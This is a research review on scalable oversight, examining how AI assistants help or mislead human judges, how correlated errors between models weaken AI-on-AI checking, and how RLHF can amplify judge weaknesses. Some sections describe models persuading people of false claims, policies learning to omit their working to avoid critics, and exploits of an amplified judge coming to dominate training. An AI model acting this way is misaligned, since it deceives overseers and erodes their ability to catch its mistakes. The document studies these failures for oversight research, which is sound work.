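The same study found this pattern among people whose assistant split each question into subtasks and suggested answers to them. Their majority answers were right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% without help. But on questions that the Gemini model got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. When they judged detailed plans for AI agents, they recognized fewer of the unsafe plans (84.9%, down from 89.7%) but recognized more of the safe ones.

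### Agreeing too often, or at the wrong times

Judges can follow an assistant too often, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong questions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to distinguish these two errors.

Suppose the 100 questions have two choices each, and judges never change an answer that the assistant agrees with. Before seeing the assistant's answers, the judges disagree with it on 40 questions. The assistant is right on 30 of these and the judges on 10. With help, the judges switch to the assistant's answer on 26 of the 30 and 6 of the 10, or 32 in all. A perfect judge would switch on 30, so they follow the assistant only slightly too often.

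The judges in the example score 80, and a perfect judge would score 90. A judge who sided with the assistant 32 times, but always on the best questions for doing so, would score 88. Of the 10 missing points, 2 therefore come from following the assistant too often (*reliance loss*) and 8 from following it on the wrong questions (*discrimination loss*). Telling these judges to trust the assistant less would achieve little, because they mainly need help recognizing which of its answers are wrong.

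They already have some skill, since siding with the assistant on a random 32 of the 40 questions would score 76 on average. The limit of 90 is also generous, because a judge could reach it only with enough information to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues set their limit at the best a rational person could do with the information available, which may be lower.

### What a test needs

A sound test of an assistant has several parts, and leaving one out makes a particular mistake possible.

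| Part of the test | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Known right answers | Treating agreement or confidence as accuracy |
| Judges without help | Crediting the assistant with what judges could do anyway |
| The model without judges | Mistaking deference for good judgment |
| Separate results for the assistant's right and wrong answers | Missing a fall in the number of errors caught |
| Confidence before and after help | Missing judges who become surer but not more accurate |
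| Harder questions and stronger models | Expecting a gain to last when it depends on easy questions |

Comparing people who use the model with the model alone is especially important because the combination often does worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, as is usually the case when judges need help, the combination typically did worse than the AI.

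Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of two-choice questions and the key is right on 95%, with independent errors. The assistant's answer will then differ from the key on 9.5% of questions, and on half of those the assistant will be right. Judges who seem to miss the assistant's mistakes may therefore be accepting correct answers.

Researchers can also ask each person for an answer before showing the assistant's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this first answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the assistant's answer when their own was wrong and the assistant's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the assistant's was wrong. In the example, these are 87% (26 of 30) and 40% (4 of 10).

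But asking people for a first answer may change how they use the assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* suggests this step as a possible remedy for over-reliance. If it reduces over-reliance, a test that includes it will make the assistant look safer than it would be in practice without the step. Using separate groups avoids this problem but doesn't show who changed their mind.

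Studies that measure whether people rely on AI at the right times are still fairly rare. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured this objectively. They excluded several that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched answers. They also warn against measuring trust instead, because someone may trust a system that happens to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice.

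### Experts who wait until the end

RLHF is most useful for tasks that, unlike exam questions, have no answer key. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), gets the right answers for such tasks from experts.

Cotra's main example is health advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from far more medical writing than most people ever read, but it tended to continue a question the way a random internet user might. The challenge is for people without medical training to get the best advice the model can give, and for doctors to check whether they succeeded. Cotra later stressed that training should use no data from the experts. If it did, the experiment might show only that expert feedback works, which is no help once a model is better than the experts.

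Bowman and colleagues describe the full procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the judges keep adjusting the model until they believe it is reliable. Experts then examine the result, and in the outer loop researchers improve the method and try again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without the experts. The procedure tests the judges' confidence as well as their accuracy, because they have to decide when the model is good enough.

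One commenter on Cotra's proposal doubted that the problem had a good solution. The commenter compared it to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve hiring a lawyer who knows how to write it. People have dealt with this situation for centuries, the commenter argued, yet someone who understands both the business and the law would still usually write a much better contract. Another commenter pointed out that people mostly agree on what makes medical advice good, so success there might not carry over to questions about values.

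It is also unclear what happens when no expert is better than the model. Cotra guesses that a method that had worked in several fields, and for judges of different abilities, would probably keep working as models went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. That seems plausible for a small step, but the effect of a large one is harder to predict. Suitable tasks are already hard to find. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reviewed more than forty datasets and rejected many, often because models already got nearly everything right.

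### Answering if you know, deferring if you don't

In a March 2026 paper, Recchia and colleagues asked whether people with an assistant judge its answers or mostly accept them. They first reanalyzed the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people chatting with a model had done better than both the model and unaided people. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but the reading test did not.

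The exam transcripts are consistent with people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. But the transcripts would look similar if people had asked the model more about harder questions without deferring to it, so they can't show how much of the gain came from deference.

However much this strategy contributed, its advantage shrinks as models improve. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right on a share a of both groups. The judge's score is k + (1 − k)a, which is k(1 − a) higher than the model's. If k is 30%, the advantage is 12 percentage points when the model is right 60% of the time, but only 1.5 points when it is right 95% of the time. If the questions also become harder, so that the judge knows only 5% of the answers, the advantage falls to 0.25 points.

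### Two experiments with unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people were unlikely to know the answers. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on 75% of them, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

The published paper treats the first experiment as preliminary and only summarizes it, but the 2025 preprint gives the details. In it, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. They had no access to the web. Half could also read the model's arguments for both answers.

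In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised the probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and revised the probability again. Half of them also got a list of questions GPT-4 suggested looking into.

| Help | Participants' accuracy | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
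| Chat with the model | 69% | 75% |
| Chat, with arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| Model's answer, then web research | 74% | 75% |
| Model's answer, then web research with suggested questions | 73% | 75% |

Neither addition significantly improved scores overall, and no group scored higher than it would have by always accepting the model's answer. Participants in the second experiment did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, if everyone spent the full 20 minutes on each question. A shortage of participants probably doesn't explain why the suggested questions had no significant effect, because the spread of the scores makes a benefit of more than about one point unlikely for similar people answering the same test questions.

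The first experiment included a more hopeful result, which the preprint's abstract mentions and the published one omits. On questions the model got wrong, people who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate than those who didn't. This finding was exploratory. With both groups combined, people answered only 72 of these 192 cases correctly, or 37.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 correct cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people had noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Errors would be harder to catch this way if the model were more consistent.

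In the second experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many reasoned that the answer must be right because they had found nothing against it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

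Someone who searches for errors and finds none can be right to become more confident. Suppose a person thinks the model's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose 40% of wrong answers without casting doubt on any right ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 83% (0.75/0.90). But the search would also lead the person to reject 40% of the wrong answers. Average confidence in wrong answers would therefore fall from 75% to 50%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

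This suggests that participants overestimated how likely their research was to reveal a mistake. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. The evidence is limited because the model was wrong on only 12 questions, and online material about those questions may have been unusually misleading.

The suggested questions left people just as ready to move toward wrong answers and made them somewhat less sure of right ones. Subject experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions the model got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

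The preprint also reports on ten people who researched the same questions online without any model. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the model held good researchers back. But the assisted participants' scores clustered near 75%, as one would expect if most of them usually gave the model's answer.

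Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help on two-choice questions with non-expert judges, and didn't test stronger methods such as multi-round debate. They write in the published abstract that the results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", a caution missing from the preprint's abstract. They recommend comparing any new method with a person who simply reads the model's chosen answer and its argument. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a method had beaten that baseline.

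### An answer, then an explanation

People in the second experiment saw the model's answer and its reasoning together, so the results can't show which had more influence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each step.

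| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but not more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but not more accurate.

The students scored 49.8%, almost the same as the 52% they would apparently have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. That is probably a better baseline than the AI's past accuracy of about 76%, which the students knew and which would suggest that they relied on the AI too little. Each half of the experiment ended once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times, and the paper's detailed breakdown seems to cover only the 206 puzzles on which they differed. Its percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of these and wrong on 98.

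The overall figures in the table are so close to this breakdown that both probably describe the same puzzles. If so, the students' first answers were right on about 76 of the 98 puzzles that the AI got wrong, but after seeing its answer they were right on only 33. Overall accuracy would then have risen by 13 points even though the students lost more than half of their right answers on these puzzles, much as in the example of the 100 questions.

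Explanations worked much better in another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got six of the ten questions right, so the deference baseline was 60%. Students scored 72.5% when they saw its answers with explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers. With explanations, they accepted 89% of its right answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written arguments better than visual patterns, although the two experiments also used different models.

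This is good evidence that an explanation can help people judge an answer instead of just accepting it. But the experiment had only four wrong answers and no unaided group, so it can't show whether students caught more of the AI's mistakes than they would have alone.

### Scoring confidence

More confidence isn't a problem if it is justified. One way to check is to measure *calibration error*. Researchers group answers by the judge's stated confidence, compare the confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and average the differences. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, help from the model raised average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, but accuracy rose less, and calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. On the reading test, confidence rose even more, from 38% to 75%, but calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points. Those readers could check what the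 model said against the story, so their extra confidence was mostly justified.

The *Brier score* measures accuracy and confidence together. It is the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability the judge gives to an answer, and x is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

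A judge can get a good Brier score by deferring to the assistant. In the example of the 100 questions, suppose that unaided judges are right 60% of the time and always 60% sure, so their score is 0.24. If they instead accept all the assistant's answers and are always 80% sure, their score improves to 0.16 and their calibration is perfect, but they no longer catch any mistakes. The score does penalize excessive confidence, and would worsen to 0.18 if they were 95% sure.

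This can make helpful assistance look harmful. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw arguments for both answers had worse Brier scores than people who didn't, even though they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers explain that the people who didn't see both arguments confidently deferred to a model that was right 75% of the time, which is good for the average score. Calculating separate Brier scores for the assistant's right and wrong answers would reveal the difference. A judge who accepts every answer with 80% confidence scores 0.04 on the right answers but 0.64 on the wrong ones.

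### Flaws, ratings and agreement

When researchers have no answer key, they often report things that are easier to count, such as the number of flaws judges find. But some of the extra flaws may not be real, so flaws that researchers planted themselves are better evidence.

Lower ratings are just as ambiguous. OpenAI's labelers rated summaries lower when they saw critiques, which could mean they noticed more real problems or the critiques made them harsher about everything. Lowering every rating equally wouldn't change what a reward model learns from comparisons, since only the difference between two outputs' ratings matters. Critiques improve the training data only if they lower the ratings of bad outputs more than those of good ones.

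Judges can agree more often because they have all found the truth or because they are all following the same assistant. Suppose two judges from the example answer independently, all the questions have two choices, and the questions within each row of the table are equally hard. Their rate of agreement rises from 52.5% without help to 86% with help, even though they catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

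Voting then makes the problem worse. Three unaided judges would outvote the assistant on about 10 of its 20 mistakes. Three assisted judges would outvote it on only about 2, fewer than the 4 that a single assisted judge would catch.

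## Errors that assistants introduce

Help can lower a judge's accuracy as well as raise it. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Recchia and colleagues cite. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, but 0.46 better than people alone where the people were stronger.

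One group of experiments in the review used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would mean that an assistant helps judges least on the tasks they do worst alone.

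Help usually improved people's performance, but the averages show that people waste some of what a good assistant offers, either by accepting its mistakes or by overruling it when it is right.

Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so the loss may not have grown. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

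Several different errors could lie behind these losses, and researchers have tested only some of the countermeasures on people.

| Error | Countermeasure | Evidence from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong suggestions | Arguments for both answers | Judges accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones |
| Accepting wrong suggestions | Answering before seeing the help | Mixed |
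| Accepting wrong suggestions | Pay for accuracy | No reduction in over-reliance |
| Accepting wrong suggestions | Planted mistakes, with a reward for catching them | Little or none |
| Missing what the assistant omits | Searching before reading the critique | Little or none |
| Believing invented flaws | Mixing in outputs known to be good | Little or none |
| Mistakes that assistant and policy share | An assistant from another developer | None, and tests on models show little benefit |
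| Persuasive assistants | Rewarding the assistant for judges' accuracy | Little or none |
| Loss of skill | Regular work without help | Indirect |

### Over-reliance

Si and colleagues measured how much a convincing wrong explanation misleads people. They used 200 claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia, half of them true. ChatGPT read ten passages about each claim and explained whether the claim was true, and its verdict was right 78% of the time. Five groups of 16 people then judged 20 claims each. The table shows their accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict and claims where it didn't.

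| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, well below chance. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, so they apparently didn't notice the errors. Some said quotes from the passages had convinced them, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

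Seeing explanations for both answers raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points where that explanation was right. ChatGPT could defend false claims too well. For example, when asked to support the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, ChatGPT wrote that he does, although he ranks fifth.

Given those two effects, showing both sides raises overall accuracy only if the assistant is wrong more than 40% of the time (14/35). At ChatGPT's error rate of 22%, it lowers overall accuracy by about 6 points. It therefore makes more sense for doubtful cases than for every case, though it may not help even there. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing two opposing outputs made no clear difference on the doubtful sentences, where the model was wrong almost 40% of the time.

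Another countermeasure is to have judges answer before they see the AI's help. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study and the students in Cohen and colleagues' study all answered first, and both groups still moved toward the AI's wrong answers. They might have moved further without that step.

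### Paying judges to catch mistakes

Paying people for accuracy has had disappointing results. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and RLHF still made the model's wrong answers more convincing to them. Jain and colleagues also offered a bonus, but it didn't reduce over-reliance.

Part of the explanation may be that judges who are paid for accuracy have little reason to check a good assistant. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a careful check catches half of its mistakes, checking changes one judgment in 40. At an extra $1.50 per correct judgment, each check earns the judge less than 4 cents on average, though it may take several minutes.

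Developers could make checking more worthwhile by planting wrong suggestions. If these raise the share of wrong suggestions to 20%, the average check is worth 15 cents. Developers could also pay judges for catching the assistant's mistakes. A reward of $10 per mistake would add 25 cents to the value of a check at the original 5% error rate. They would also need to penalize judges for rejecting right suggestions, or judges could earn the reward by rejecting everything. The two ideas work best together, because developers can pay the reward only when they know the assistant is wrong, as they always do with mistakes they planted.

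Researchers have often used planted flaws to measure how many errors people catch, but that doesn't show that planting mistakes in an assistant's advice would make judges more careful, or that the care would carry over to natural mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on misleading outputs from ordinary RLHF. People who practise on planted mistakes could have the same difficulty with natural ones.

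### Anchoring and attention

An assistant can distort a judgment without making a false claim. One way is through *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion one meets. A detailed critique can have a similar effect by mentioning some points and leaving out others.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, ran a small trial with a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new reviewers received a detailed critique by ChatGPT, with no rating. They could also consult the paper, and two did. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6. One explanation the researchers offer is that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses pulled their ratings toward the borderline. All four new reviewers found the work easier than ordinary reviewing,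 and three thought it improved the quality of their output.

This is weak evidence, since it covers one paper and the two groups were different people. But it illustrates how judges might agree only because they all started from the same text.

Tufano and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that critiques influence where people look. Developers who started with a review mostly kept to the places it mentioned, while those who worked alone commented on widely varying places.

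The loss of variety matters when several people judge the same output. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw without assistance. At least one of three independent reviewers would then find it 78% of the time. If a critique that omits the flaw halves each reviewer's chance, that figure falls to 49%.

The assistant's choices can also be consistently biased. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), the latest models tend to draw their criticism of research papers from the appendix. A person who follows such a review might check the appendix closely but barely examine the main argument.

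Judges could search for flaws themselves before they read the critique, which should preserve some of the variety. A shorter critique might also steer them less, but Wang and colleagues point out that it could leave out evidence judges need.

### Invented flaws in good outputs

CriticGPT reported some bugs that did not exist, which showed that a critic can lower the rating of a good output. As with judges' own errors, the lasting damage comes from bias, when the critic reports more nonexistent flaws in some kinds of output than in others.

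A critic's tendency to attack appendices could produce such a bias, because an answer that shows more of its working gives the critic more to attack. Suppose invented flaws lower the reward by 0.3 on average for answers with full working and by 0.1 for answers without it. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy implies that training would multiply the ratio of answers without working to answers with it by about seven (exp(0.2/0.1) is 7.4). The policy would learn to leave out its working, which would make its real mistakes harder to find.

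To detect this, developers could mix in outputs that they know to be good and measure how much the critic lowers the ratings of those outputs. Without them, a critic's findings are hard to interpret. In another part of the peer-review trial, ChatGPT checked the four original human reviews and reported faults in all of them, such as superficial or inaccurate comments. Wang and colleagues treat these reports as reasons for a closer look, since nobody had established which faults were real.

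### Mistakes that the assistant shares with the policy

ChatGPT also checked its own critique and found no faults. The critique may have been better than the human reviews, but a model has trouble finding mistakes that it would make itself. This is a serious problem when the assistant resembles the policy.

Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes in a set of answers. On a second look, it catches and corrects 80 of them before a judge sees the answers, leaving 20 that it classifies as correct. An assistant that would miss 20 of the original 100 mistakes will miss about 4 of the remaining 20 if its misses are independent of the policy's, but all 20 if it is a copy of the policy.

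Between these extremes, if policy and assistant both miss a share m of mistakes and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(assistant misses a mistake that the policy missed) = m + ρ(1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.56, this is 65%, or 13 of the 20.

An assistant can also make the judge less careful. Suppose a judge working alone would find 30% of the mistakes that the assistant misses. With the assistant, the judge confirms every mistake the assistant flags, but checks less carefully when the assistant flags nothing and finds only 10% of the mistakes the assistant missed.

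| Assistant | Missed, of the original 100 | Missed, of the remaining 20 | Left after the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14 |
| Independent of the policy | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 20 | 13 | 12 |
| Copy of the policy | 20 | 20 | 18 |

The copy is worse than no assistant, yet all three assistants would score the same on a test of all 100 mistakes. Shared errors matter so much because the policy could have corrected most of the mistakes it recognizes. The judge therefore needs help mainly with the ones the policy misses, where an assistant similar to the policy is least useful. A fair test has to use the mistakes that remain after the policy has checked its own work.

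### How far models' errors coincide

The correlation of 0.56 is a real measurement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers express the loss of information as an effective number of judges:

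n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Wrong labels could inflate the figure for the strong models, because three accurate judges will all seem to make the same error on a mislabeled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for the ten weaker judges. But the same number of wrong labels would matter more for models that seem to err on only 8% of pairs.

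Other measurements also show that models' errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. These figures don't prove that the models reason alike, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But an assistant that chooses the same wrong answer as the policy doesn't help the judge, whatever the reason for the overlap.

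In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation must come from events nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation is based on only five topics and narrowly misses statistical significance. If it holds up, models may have learned some of their errors from people, and a judge could make the same errors as both the assistant and the policy and so fail to catch them.

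Shared errors can also raise the ratings that one model gives another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

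### Assistants from different developers

Using an assistant from a different developer seems to do little to reduce shared errors. On the same pairs, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Google models. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 points after accounting for other features.

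Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one lowers the correlation to 0.07, but a good assistant also needs to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues' averages imply that a leading model gets about 11 of 100 pairs wrong. A leading model from another developer would disagree with it on about 6 of those 11, and on about 6 of the 89 it got right. A typical weaker model would also disagree on about 6 of the 11, but on 29 of the 89. A judge who rechecks every disagreement would make 12 checks with the strong assistant and 35 with the weak one, and would find about the same number of errors with either.

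Voting among models doesn't solve the problem either. On the Colombian law questions, 15 models voting together were right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, though with so many models, some would be right by luck. Given that figure, it may still help to show judges where the models disagree, which a vote hides. These studies used no human judges, so they don't show whether people would make good use of the disagreements.

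### Assistants that learn to persuade

An assistant trained on judges' approval may learn to be convincing instead of accurate, just as a policy can. Judges may prefer an assistant that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could move average belief substantially in either direction. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people whose model argued against it.

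If developers used those ratings as a reward, they would be rewarding the model that misled people. The experiment shows that a judge's opinion of an assistant is a poor measure of whether the assistant helped. It doesn't show that training on such ratings would produce a misleading model, because the model in the experiment was instructed to lie. Later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs, but someone has to know that the first conversation was misleading in order to correct it.

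Wen and colleagues' results with policies support this. After RLHF, judges approved more wrong outputs, and often did so confidently. An assistant that made judges confident in its mistakes would also make them less likely to ask for a second opinion.

A safer reward would depend on whether judges reach the right answer with the assistant's help, measured on questions whose answers the developers already know. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading a judge of a wrong answer. Developers would still have to hope that it behaves the same way on questions whose answers they don't know.

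### Judges who stop practising

A judge who mostly reads an assistant's findings may gradually lose the ability to find errors without help. There is little direct evidence of this in RLHF. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

Jain and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their unaided judges became more accurate with practice, until even quotes no longer helped them. Judges who always have help may miss some of that improvement, and this loss would also make routing less effective. In that study, an 11-point drop in people's accuracy on the doubtful cases would have eliminated their advantage over the model.

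Developers could have judges do some of their work, perhaps one task in ten, without the assistant's help. This would keep the judges in practice and provide some training data free of the assistant's errors. If some of these tasks had known answers, developers could also check whether the judges' own accuracy was falling.

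## What happens when assisted judgments train the model

Most studies of assistance examine the judge's answers but don't train a model on them. McAleese and colleagues, for example, considered it too expensive to train one policy on judgments made with their critic and another on judgments made without it. Results from such studies may not carry over to a trained policy, because much of the benefit of a good label can be lost in training, and long training can make a rare judging mistake common.

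### From the label to the policy

An ordinary reward model sees only the output, so it has to predict the choices of a judge who also saw the help. This works for flaws that the reward model can learn to recognize by itself. In the earlier example of the function that opens files, it could learn that checking only how a path begins is a bad sign.

Suppose 60% of a policy's programs are sound, 20% have a path flaw like that one, and 20% have a timing flaw that the reward model can't tell from sound code. With a critic's help, judges pick a sound program over a flawed one 90% of the time, and they toss a coin between two flawed ones. The reward model has to give sound programs and those with timing flaws the same reward. Together, these programs beat the ones with path flaws 80% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1.39. The formula for the best policy then gives these shares:

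| Training | Sound | Path flaw | Timing flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Reward model sees the program, β = 1 | 71% | 6% | 24% |
| Reward model sees the program, β = 0.1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Reward model also sees the critique, β = 1 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

Timing flaws become slightly more common, even though the judges caught them as often as path flaws. Optimizing harder doesn't help, because the reward contains no information about timing flaws. Developers could run the critic on every output during training and show its critique to the reward model, but then the critic's consistent mistakes would become systematic errors in the reward.

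Some wrong labels may do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three model pairings where a critic helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right answers stayed about the same. They consider it more valuable to reduce wrong approvals than wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

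Elasky and colleagues are probably right about long training, because a policy can learn to produce the particular wrong answers that the judge approves. Simple averages don't support their distinction between approving wrong answers and rejecting right ones. If a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, right answers earn 0.6 more reward on average than wrong ones, and reducing either error by 10 points raises this difference to 0.7.

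### The cost of judging

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can make. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes training chat assistants on 250,000 episodes. If a person spent 50 minutes on each, as McAleese and colleagues' reviewers typically did on code, judging them all would take about 100 years of full-time work.

Assistance can make judging slower, since reading a critique or checking a quote takes time. If judging an output costs ten times as much as producing it, developers who want to spend less on judging than on producing have to judge fewer than one output in ten. The reward model scores the rest. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the reward model learned from 5,000 comparisons, or one for every 50 episodes. A few expensive judgments may not contain enough information to determine the reward for the other outputs.

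Developers can also use cheap labels for most comparisons and human labels for the rest. *RLTHF* (2025) tested how policies trained this way performed. An AI labeled the comparisons, people corrected a targeted 6–7% of them, and a reward model trained on the corrected labels relabeled the full dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained policies' outputs with those of the starting model.

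On conversations, a policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels won 49% of the time, no better than the starting model, while one trained only on human labels won 56%. On summaries, they won 59% and 60% respectively. The policy trained on the mixed labels beat both on both tasks, as well as a policy trained on AI labels plus the same number of randomly placed human labels. A model judged the final outputs, so it may have shared some preferences with the AI labeler. The results are evidence for routing more than for showing judges a critique, but they show that a small amount of well-placed human judgment can improve the policy itself.

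### Outputs that exploit an amplified judge

In the 2019 discussion of William_S's post, Wei Dai raised a worry about long training that applies however good the help is. If the amplified judge has a weakness, training will sooner or later sample an answer that gets a high score without being good. The update makes that answer more probable, so training samples it more often and reinforces it again, until the model gives it most of the time. This can happen even if nobody looks for the weakness and the model has no intention to deceive.

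The formula for the best policy shows how sudden this can be. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in a million answers, and its reward is 2 higher than an ordinary answer's. With β at 1, the exploit makes up about 7 in a million answers. With β at 0.2 it makes up 2%, and with β at 0.1 it makes up 99.8%.

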